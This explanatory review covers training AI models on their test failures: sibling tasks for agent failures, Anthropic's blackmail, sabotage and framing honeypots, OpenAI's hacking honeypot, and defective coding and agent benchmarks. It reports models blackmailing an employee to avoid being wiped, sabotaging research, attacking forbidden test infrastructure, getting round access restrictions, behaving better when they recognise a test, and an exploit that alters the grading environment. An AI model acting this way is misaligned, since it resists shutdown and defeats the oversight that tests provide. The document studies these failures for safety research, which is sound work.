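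An earlier method, *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023), looks for subgroups of data on which a model does badly, then estimates how much new examples would help each subgroup and how much they might harm performance elsewhere. It selects the subgroups most likely to improve without lowering overall performance, and a language model then generates new examples for them with human help. Accuracy rose both on the difficult subgroups and overall in two tasks, sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

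How much a subgroup's improvement raises overall accuracy depends on the subgroup's size. If a subgroup makes up 2% of inputs, a ten-point improvement there raises overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. A loss of 0.3 points on all other inputs would more than cancel that gain.

### Checking that a weakness recurs

A plausible explanation of a failure can be wrong. In the leap-year example, the team could test its explanation by asking about other leap years, with different dates and wording, before writing hundreds of training questions. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions in a software environment.

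When an agent fails a task, a language model reads the record of its actions and proposes what the mistake was, when it happened, what triggered it and what action would have corrected it. For example, an agent may compute a total from a spreadsheet but stop without saving the required report. ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or output format. One sibling might require the agent to query a database and save the result as a different kind of file. If the agent again stops without saving, the mistake has recurred, but trying to save the file and failing is a different mistake.

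Huang and colleagues judge an explanation only if it has at least three siblings. If the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, they attribute it to the agent's general behavior. If it recurs in none, they call it task-specific, and they treat anything in between as weak evidence. They tested 119 explanations this way.

| Outcome | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 | 16.8% |
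| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| Recurred in none | 48 | 40.3% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings recurred nowhere, and only about a fifth met the criterion for general behavior. A team that wrote training data for every plausible explanation could waste much of its budget. But the test misses some real weaknesses. If an agent makes a mistake on one attempt in five, the mistake has a 13% chance of not appearing in three siblings with three attempts each.

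The experiments also show that a useful diagnosis may have to be much narrower than a category like "incomplete work." Huang and colleagues sorted one set of 961 failures into eight fixed categories, and 264 were classed as incomplete work. Their own method, which groups failures by cause, spread those 264 across 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action and never taken it, while others had kept researching without producing a file. In the full collection of 1,244 failures, 361 shared a cause with no other failure, so even a large set leaves many failures that developers can't group.

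Building good siblings is difficult too. ProbeAgent rejected the result in 987 of 1,451 rounds (68%) of constructing and checking tasks. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Reinforcement learning on such a task could teach the agent the shortcut. Huang and colleagues didn't fine-tune any agents, so their experiments don't show how much targeting only recurring weaknesses improves training.

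## The case for treating a failed safety test as a symptom

Some failures matter mainly because of what they suggest about a model's behavior elsewhere. For example, an AI agent in a simulated company might threaten to reveal an employee's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Few users will put a model in that position, but a model that resorts to blackmail there may also deceive people or sabotage their work in situations nobody has tested.

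A model's disposition is its tendency to act in a certain way across many kinds of situation, and a safety test samples only a few of them. If developers train the model on close imitations of the test, it may learn to behave well in similar situations without changing its behavior elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations that give it an incentive to do so, and 1% of those situations resemble the test. Training that eliminates misbehavior only in that 1% would lower the test result from 20% to zero, but the overall rate only to 19.8%.

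Developers who treat a failed test as a symptom try to teach the missing principle, such as why an agent should let the people responsible for it shut it down, using material that doesn't resemble the test. They then run the test to see whether the lesson carries over. No list of practice questions could cover every situation in which an agent might gain from misconduct, though a few hundred can cover nearly every case of a rule as short as the one for leap years.

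### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

The main evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempts to correct misconduct by its Claude models in three fictional tests. The tests are honeypots, which offer a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In the blackmail test, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email and a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. A second test gives the model a chance to sabotage research, such as a cancer project, and a third to frame someone for a crime.

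According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The main comparison of training methods used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests. Sonnet 4's initial training on general text ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that text couldn't have included anything about them.

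### Teaching the behavior or the reasons

The researchers began by training against the tests, using Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats can sabotage a rival system before a trial that will decide which of them gets the work. Claude responded to the scenarios, and another model filtered out the responses in which Claude misbehaved. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Every transcript showed correct behavior in a situation much like the tests, yet misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

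Next, the researchers changed how Claude answered each scenario by adding instructions to its system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before a conversation. In the most effective version, they told Claude to think carefully about its role, acknowledge uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the AI still declined to misbehave but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and enlarging the set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

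The first attempt may have had a weak result partly because it trained the model on its own ordinary answers. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most runs, so removing the bad answers left mostly answers it was already likely to write, and supervised fine-tuning on such examples changes a model little. The added instructions produced answers the model would not have given by default, so part of the advantage of these answers may come from their being unfamiliar rather than from their ethical content.

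In a third approach, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a user designs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks how far to raise the limit for automated responses. Claude declines to name a number and recommends consulting operations staff and perhaps regulators. It suggests automating small, reversible measures while people continue to approve the large ones.

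Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, although the model in the advice conversations was never under threat and never had to act on its own. In the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice considered five options. It rejected blackmail as a violation of its values and decided to comply because the company's leaders had the authority to wipe it.

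| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Look-alike scenarios, correct behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alike scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |

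The last row comes from an experiment in which the researchers skipped steps in producing the advice. Claude normally started from sections of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It drafted and revised a user's message, answered it under instructions to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. Skipping the revision of the user's message had little effect (2%). Skipping the final rewrite left misconduct at 19%, barely better than with no training.

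Conversations about ethical dilemmas are therefore not enough by themselves, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal. This makes the 28-fold reduction in data harder to interpret. The advice went through a final rewrite against the constitution, while the look-alike answers relied on added instructions, so some of the reduction may come from better answers rather than less familiar situations.

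### How a better score can hide the problem

Training on the advice and training on the larger set of look-alike scenarios appear to work equally well on the three honeypots. However, the look-alike scenarios did not improve results on a broader automated assessment of misconduct that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behavior, ahead of models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of look-alikes.

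Training on the look-alikes also made the honeypots less useful for detecting a harmful disposition. Suppose half of all candidate models have such a disposition, and the blackmail test catches 90% of these models and never fails a sound one. A pass then lowers the chance that a model has the disposition from 50% to 9%. If harmful models learn to pass and the test catches only 5% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 49%. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky even though it improves the score.

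Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the look-alike scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the models differ in many other ways.

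A model may also pass because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, states that the model recognized many of the company's test environments and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

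Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a similar passage from the Haiku 4.5 system card. Anthropic withheld full results on related honeypots involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes because the model showed clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios. None of these sources shows that training on similar scenarios caused the recognition, although training on thousands of them could plausibly teach a model what such a test looks like. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but a perfect score is weak evidence if the model recognizes the situation as artificial.

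### A gap in the earlier training

To find a better remedy, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training in other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned from general text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible.

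Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. The models had practiced refusing harmful requests in chat but had hardly practiced behaving well as agents that could send emails or change files. Advocates of a representative sample would recognize the problem, since the safety data no longer covered how people used the models.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model without relevant training treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues the story. The general text that models train on includes a lot of science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In the cancer research test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the character called Claude. Training on 14 million tokens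 of stories about AIs that follow the constitution reduced misconduct, even though the researchers had not aimed the stories at blackmail or the other honeypots.

The researchers also tried to fill the gap directly by adding descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to existing safety conversations for reinforcement learning, without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the honeypots than a model trained only on the original conversations. The difference was small but significant. This result fits the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because adding something to the training data can help even if its absence didn't cause the failure.

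In another experiment, models learned about the constitution before any training in conversation. Claude wrote the training documents, which discussed or illustrated the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which emphasized stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced it from 65% to 19%.

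These figures aren't comparable with the fall from 22% to 1%, because they cover only blackmail and the researchers started from a model at an earlier stage of training. But they show that training on material that never mentions the test had an effect. Many of the stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, and they describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. In another experiment with a smaller Claude model, the advantage of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

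However, the models had not fully learned the lesson. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

### Narrow faults and broad dispositions

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). A narrow fault has a limited set of triggers, so developers can cover them with training examples and check the fix with new ones. A broad disposition appears in many different situations, and training on examples from one may not change the model's behavior in the others. The researchers place blackmail in this second group.

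Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that repairing one jailbreak may do little about others. They had AI agents develop training methods to correct safety failures in small open models from several companies. The agents could see their test scores but not the questions, and the rules barred them from training on test material.

One team of agents tried to raise a model's score on a single test of prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a document or web page hijacks a model that is processing it. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection tests, the same method closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak test. All three improved scores on their own test,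 but the average change on the tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

Because the agents never saw the questions, these results suggest that choosing a method by its score on one test can be enough to produce a narrow repair. The same concern applies to the advice data for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues started from a summary of the behavior that worried them, generated conversations about relevant principles, and compared many versions of the training data by their honeypot results. The honeypots were not fully held out, even though the advice data contained nothing like them, so the better result on the broader assessment is stronger evidence than the 1% misconduct rate.

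Chen and colleagues also found that tests can guide a repair without making it narrow. When the agents had to improve three to five tests of the same failure at once, their leading method also improved a held-out test for all ten kinds of failure in the experiment, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. A set of failed tests can thus be a reasonable target if the tests differ enough that no single trick works on all of them.

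Developers have no reliable way to tell a narrow fault from a broad disposition before training. Chen and colleagues concluded that how well a repair transfers is hard to predict without running the experiment. Developers can still gather evidence by varying the failed test. If the model fails only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or format, the fault is probably narrow. If it still fails when the setting, the tools, the goal and the kind of misconduct all change, a broad disposition is more likely.

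Huang and colleagues' sibling tasks provide some of this evidence. But sibling tasks keep the suspected trigger, so they can show that an agent repeatedly forgets to save its report, but not that it neglects its duties in general. To test for a suspected general disposition, developers also need tasks with different triggers. For example, they could check whether an agent that blackmails to avoid a shutdown also falsifies records to reach a sales target.

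To help judge whether direct training is enough, developers can train a spare copy of the model on a few hundred scenarios that resemble the failed test. They can then test the copy on new scenarios of the same kind and on situations that don't resemble the test. If misconduct falls in both, direct training may be enough. If it falls only in the similar scenarios, they need different training material. The failed test still works on the original model, which hasn't been trained on the similar scenarios. But the developers have used the dissimilar situations to choose their training data, so they need another set for the final check.

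When the evidence is unclear, it is safer to assume that a failed test reflects a broad disposition than a narrow fault. If that assumption is wrong, developers waste some effort on data they didn't need. If they wrongly assume the fault is narrow, they may leave the danger in place with a test that no longer detects it.

### Evidence from a second developer

The experiments on Claude come from one developer and mostly use its small and medium-sized models, and the three honeypots resemble one another. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. They also caution that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since reported other failures, such as covertly changing code and helping a user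 conceal fraud, in simulations with models from several developers.

OpenAI has had less success with training on documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the company's experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one. A third copy got neither set of documents. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

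On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy trained on examples of good behavior did best and the copy trained on examples of bad behavior did worst. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, and the three copies had similar average scores on tests of agents. In the conversational tests, both kinds of document often helped, which suggests that the documents' subject mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

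This result limits what developers can expect from documents, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic combined its documents with further training in good behavior. Blackmail was also one of the exceptions in OpenAI's experiment, where both kinds of document substantially improved behavior and documents about good behavior helped more. The fall from 65% to 19% in Anthropic's experiment was on a blackmail test too, so it may overstate how much such documents help elsewhere.

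Training on broad traits gave more encouraging results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of realistic conversations to OpenAI's usual mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, and rewarded the model in them for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better than a model trained without these conversations, using the same amount of compute, on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. Training for these traits only in conversations about health also improved behavior on other subjects.

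The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues supports the assumption that a model has broad dispositions that training can change. It can't show whether treating a failed test as a symptom works better than training on look-alikes, because the researchers were not trying to repair a failed test. They ask whether the many tests of alignment measure one coherent thing or mostly a model's responses to particular situations. Improvement on 44 of the 53 benchmarks suggests that the tests have something in common, although the other nine did not improve.

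The closest parallel to Anthropic's work involves a released model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a honeypot that OpenAI developed after earlier models misbehaved on difficult hacking exercises. The model had to break into a target system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI chose nearly impossible problems and hid a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

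OpenAI says it did not build honeypot training tasks to target this test. It trained Astra on varied applications of its Model Spec, which has much the same role as Anthropic's constitution, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra also improved on tests that OpenAI wrote after training ended. When a warning or an access restriction blocked part of a task, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But OpenAI did not train a comparison version on honeypots resembling the test, so these results can't show which approach is better.

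Astra did worse on a different test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which simulated hacking exercises where the model seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by trying to insert malicious code into them. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how well the result predicts real behavior. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra therefore sometimes ignored a limit when it was unstated, even though it had respected an unstated limit in every run of OpenAI's honeypot.

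## Is the failure the model's or the test's?

The five views of what to train on disagree about whether the model or the test is at fault, whether training can fix the failure, and whether the fix holds outside the test. The question of fault needs an answer first, because a model can answer correctly and still fail a broken test, in which case there is nothing in the model to fix.

### Why broken tests collect among the failures

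Suppose 20 of the team's 500 items are broken so that the grader rejects every correct answer. A weak model fails those 20 along with hundreds of sound items, so the broken ones hardly stand out. A better model passes more of the sound items but does no better on the broken ones.

| Sound items the model fails | Broken items the model fails | Broken share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20 | 8% |
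| 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% |

In every row, only 4% of the test items are broken. The third row matches the team's 40 persistent failures, and half of that list would be items the model may already be getting right. In a random sample from the same 500 items, about 4% would be broken.

Giving the model more attempts at each test removes the tests it can sometimes pass from the list of persistent failures, but the team should expect a larger share of the remaining tests to be broken. A sound test with a pass rate of 10% will almost certainly drop off the list within 64 attempts, while a broken test will stay on it.

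### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task comes from a problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own solution.

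The 500 tasks had already been cleaned once. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older collection and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 from the rest.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every defect they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

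| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious defects | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious defect | 56 | 40.6% |

In one over-strict task, the model has to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read the type hints in that code. The developers' own solution happened to include a new function, `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. A model can solve the whole problem and still fail with an import error because it gave its function a different name.

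In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function. The developers had fixed three bugs in the same change, and the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 defective tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that o3 failed to solve consistently but 16% of the whole benchmark, so the first figure would badly overstate the benchmark's defect rate. The engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Because o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions, though they may have other faults. The 138 include tasks that o3 solved on some runs, so the defective share was probably higher among tasks it never solved.

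### How a model passes a broken test

Models can sometimes solve a defective task. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and its solution used that name.

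OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions had been in the model's training data. To look for more, the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix exactly after seeing a fragment of the task description, and Gemini recited another task from little more than its ID.

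These examples were selected, so they don't show how many of the 31 successes came from memory. A model could also derive a name from a project's conventions, or use facts from Django's release notes that any experienced Django programmer might know. Still, contamination makes a list of failures harder to interpret, since a task may be missing from it only because the solution was in the model's training data.

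Training on failed items can cause the same problem. If the team fine-tunes its model on the developers' solution to the pyreverse task, the model may learn the name `get_annotation` and pass from then on. The model could already write a working solution, so it would have learned only a name that one test requires.

### The replacement and its defects

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. When it later audited that set, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Separately, software engineers reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

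Meanwhile, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks fails only about 144. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must be passing at least 56 of the broken ones.

Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. The agents' review put about 30 tasks in that category, which leaves 170 with over-strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions. That is still 26 more than the model fails, so it passes at least 26 of them. The model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the reviewers may have judged the tasks too harshly. Broken tests and failed tests only partly overlap, so an audit that looks only at failures will miss some of the broken tests.

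### Errors that never reach the list

When a test checks too little, the model can be wrong and still pass. The mistake never appears among the failures, so a team that trains on failures won't correct it. Zhang and colleagues note that a year after its release, SWE-bench Verified still had 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. They also describe an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran their tests in an environment the agent could alter.

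Lenient grading also seems common in tests of agents that operate a computer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the built-in graders of three benchmarks with a new grader. The built-in graders passed more than 20% of the attempts that the new grader judged to be failures. Some of those disagreements may be mistakes by the new grader, which served as the standard.

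A lenient grader can also make an item the model always fails look like a mid-range item. If the grader passes one wrong attempt in five at random, a model that is always wrong has a 67% chance of at least one pass in five attempts. A team that selects mid-range items for reinforcement learning would keep this item, and training would reward only wrong attempts on it.

### Failures on other kinds of test

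*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the opposite error. The researchers took 150 public records of agents marked as failing tasks on websites, office software and desktop computers, and checked whether each agent had failed. Two language models reviewed every record, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the records, including all those on which the models disagreed.

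| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Database records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Match with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
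| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena case, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader rejected the list. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The samples for single benchmarks are small. Five wrong verdicts in 23 are compatible with a true rate from 10% to 42%, and zero in 24 is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. The overall figure of 15.3% applies to single failed runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Items that an agent fails every time could well include a larger share of wrong verdicts, since a missing battery reading makes every attempt fail.

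NVIDIA's AutoFA, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to search for the causes of failures, gives a lower figure for questions about images. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's announcement, reports that faults in the task or the grader accounted for 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks. Wrong reference answers accounted for 11% of failures on one of them, CharXiv, which consists of questions about charts in scientific papers.

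AutoFA's example reports also illustrate how a few broken items can produce many failures. Park's *AutoFA* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the software library PyTorch, reports 62 cases in which AutoFA's judge concluded that a programming test had rejected a correct answer. All 62 came from 10 problems.

Graders wrongly failed even fewer runs on FrontierPhysics, a set of 56 research tasks that physicists wrote from their own projects. In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times and that the graders failed 143 of the 168 runs. The physicists who wrote the tasks read the records of these runs, and a second group checked their conclusions. They found that the graders had wrongly failed nine runs, about 6% of the failures.

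That share is probably low for two reasons. The model still fails most of the sound tasks, as in the first row of the table of broken items, so real failures far outnumber false ones. The organizers also accepted only 56 of 182 submitted tasks, and their reviewers looked specifically for tests that rejected correct physics. Even so, correcting the nine verdicts raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, an increase of more than a third. You et al. also cite a regrading of leading physics benchmarks on which models already scored close to the maximum. In that regrading, experts traced many of the remaining failures to grader errors, wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions.

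A benchmark can rank models well and still have many defective tasks, so a reliable ranking doesn't show that the benchmark's failures are worth training on. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. A defect that lowers every agent's score by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, but it does put the defective task on every agent's list of training targets.

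### Failures that come from chance

Even if every item and every grader is sound, a model will fail some items by bad luck. If a model has a true pass rate of 70% on each of 1,000 items and gets one attempt at each, it will fail about 300. If the team then retests the same model without training it, the model will pass about 210 of those 300 items.

| First test | Passed on retest | Failed on retest | Total |
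|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Passed | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| All items | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The model passes 210 of the 300 items it had failed, because its chance of passing each one was 70% all along. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The team picked these items because the model had failed them, which was partly bad luck, and that luck doesn't repeat on most of them.

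If the team fine-tunes the model between the two tests and retests only the 300 failures, the training will seem to have fixed 70% of them even if it did nothing. Those items scored zero before training only because the team selected them for failing. Retesting the items that had passed would expose the mistake, because 210 of them would now fail.

The size of the false gain depends on the pass rates of individual items. A model that always passes 700 items and never passes the other 300 also scores 70%, but it would recover none of its failures on a retest. Most tests fall in between. Requiring five failures in a row reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If a model has a 20% chance of passing each of 100 items, it will fail about 33 of them on all five attempts, then pass about 22 of those at least once in the next five attempts without having changed. Labiad and colleagues' untrained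 model recovered some of its failures in the same way.

The remedy is an untrained control. The team reruns the original model on the same failed items, under the same conditions as the trained model, and compares the two new results. If the trained model passes 225 of the 300 and the original passes 210, training appears to have gained 15 items, or five percentage points, rather than 225. The control also accounts for other changes between the tests that would help both models, such as a repaired test machine.

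A gain of 15 could still be luck, because each count has a standard deviation of about 8 and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11. If the team runs both models five times and averages the counts, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 5, and a gain of 15 becomes fairly convincing.

### What a defective item teaches

Developers who trained on errors met this problem long before language models. AdaBoost's weights may explain why Freund and Schapire considered boosting susceptible to noise. If each rule has a weighted error rate of 30%, an example the rule gets wrong gains weight by a factor of 2.3 relative to one it gets right. After five rounds, an example that every rule got wrong weighs about 69 times as much as one that every rule got right. Good rules should miss a mislabeled example, so AdaBoost gives more and more weight to fitting the wrong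 label.

A language model can be misled in a similar way. In the earlier question about the days between 20 February and 5 March 2028, the test's author might have forgotten the leap day and entered 13 as the reference answer. If the model correctly answered 14 on every attempt, the item would still go onto the list of persistent failures.

If a test's answer key says 13 but the correct count is 14, the effect of training on it depends on the method. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model hard toward 13. Preference training uses 13 as the preferred answer and 14 as the rejected one. GRPO has no effect as long as every attempt gives 14. But if one attempt in a group of eight miscounts and gives 13, GRPO strongly reinforces it because it is the only one marked correct.

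Some defects do less damage. A test environment that crashes on every attempt gives GRPO no signal, so the team wastes only compute. An over-strict test, such as the one for pyreverse, passes a working solution only if the model happens to use the name the test expects. Training on it teaches the model an arbitrary habit along with sound programming.

A few bad items in a large and varied training set may not matter much either. Rad and colleagues found that training can still help if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. On the leap-year item, the grader accepts only a wrong answer. Selecting persistent failures for training gathers items like this from the whole pool and leaves out most of the sound items that would have outweighed them.

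In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang argue that treating defective tasks as the agent's errors in reinforcement learning for coding agents adds noise that corrupts what the agent learns. Their results concern how well people and models can assign blame for a failure, so the size of the damage to a trained model remains uncertain.

### Assigning the blame

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu and colleagues separate failures caused by an agent's limitations from those caused by a defective task, such as an ambiguous specification, a broken environment or a flaky test, which passes or fails unpredictably. They first checked whether people could agree on the cause. On a software engineering benchmark, agreement between human annotators reached 0.929 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another version of the paper covers 158 cases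 from two benchmarks, which differed considerably in their share of defective tasks.

The researchers then built AutoTriage, which uses a language model to investigate each failure. They compared three models at three levels of access: reading text only, also exploring the files, and also running code and tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the human figure. Weaker models tended to attribute too many failures to the task, and produced plausible defenses of the agent instead of finding the cause. If the team relied on one of these weaker models, it would discard failures that reveal real weaknesses along with those caused by broken tests.

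The opposite mistake happened in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests agents in many languages and sorts their failures into translation defects, grader errors and failures by the agent. Native or fluent speakers checked a sample of the automatic labels and confirmed 84 of the 91 that attributed a failure to the agent. For Japanese, though, they agreed with only 68% of all labels and reclassified several supposed agent failures as translation defects. Training on those items would be an attempt to fix translation errors by changing the agent.

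Inspecting the tests is harder for an AI agent than sorting failures into two groups. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* uses defects that benchmark authors have since acknowledged, and counts a success only when the agent identifies the right defect. An agent based on GPT-5.4 did so in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting every defective task the agent flagged, whether or not it identified the right defect, would have overstated its success rate by up to 54 percentage points.

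If 20 of the 40 test items the model fails are broken and an agent finds 35% to 60% of them, it will remove between 7 and 12 items. Between 29% and 39% of the remaining items will still be broken, assuming the agent never discards a sound one. That is a useful improvement on 50%, but the team will still need people to check the rest.

Reviewers also need to see what the model did. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from their two language models, one detected 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10. Reviewers who saw only the questions, final answers and verdicts would miss many of the grader's mistakes.

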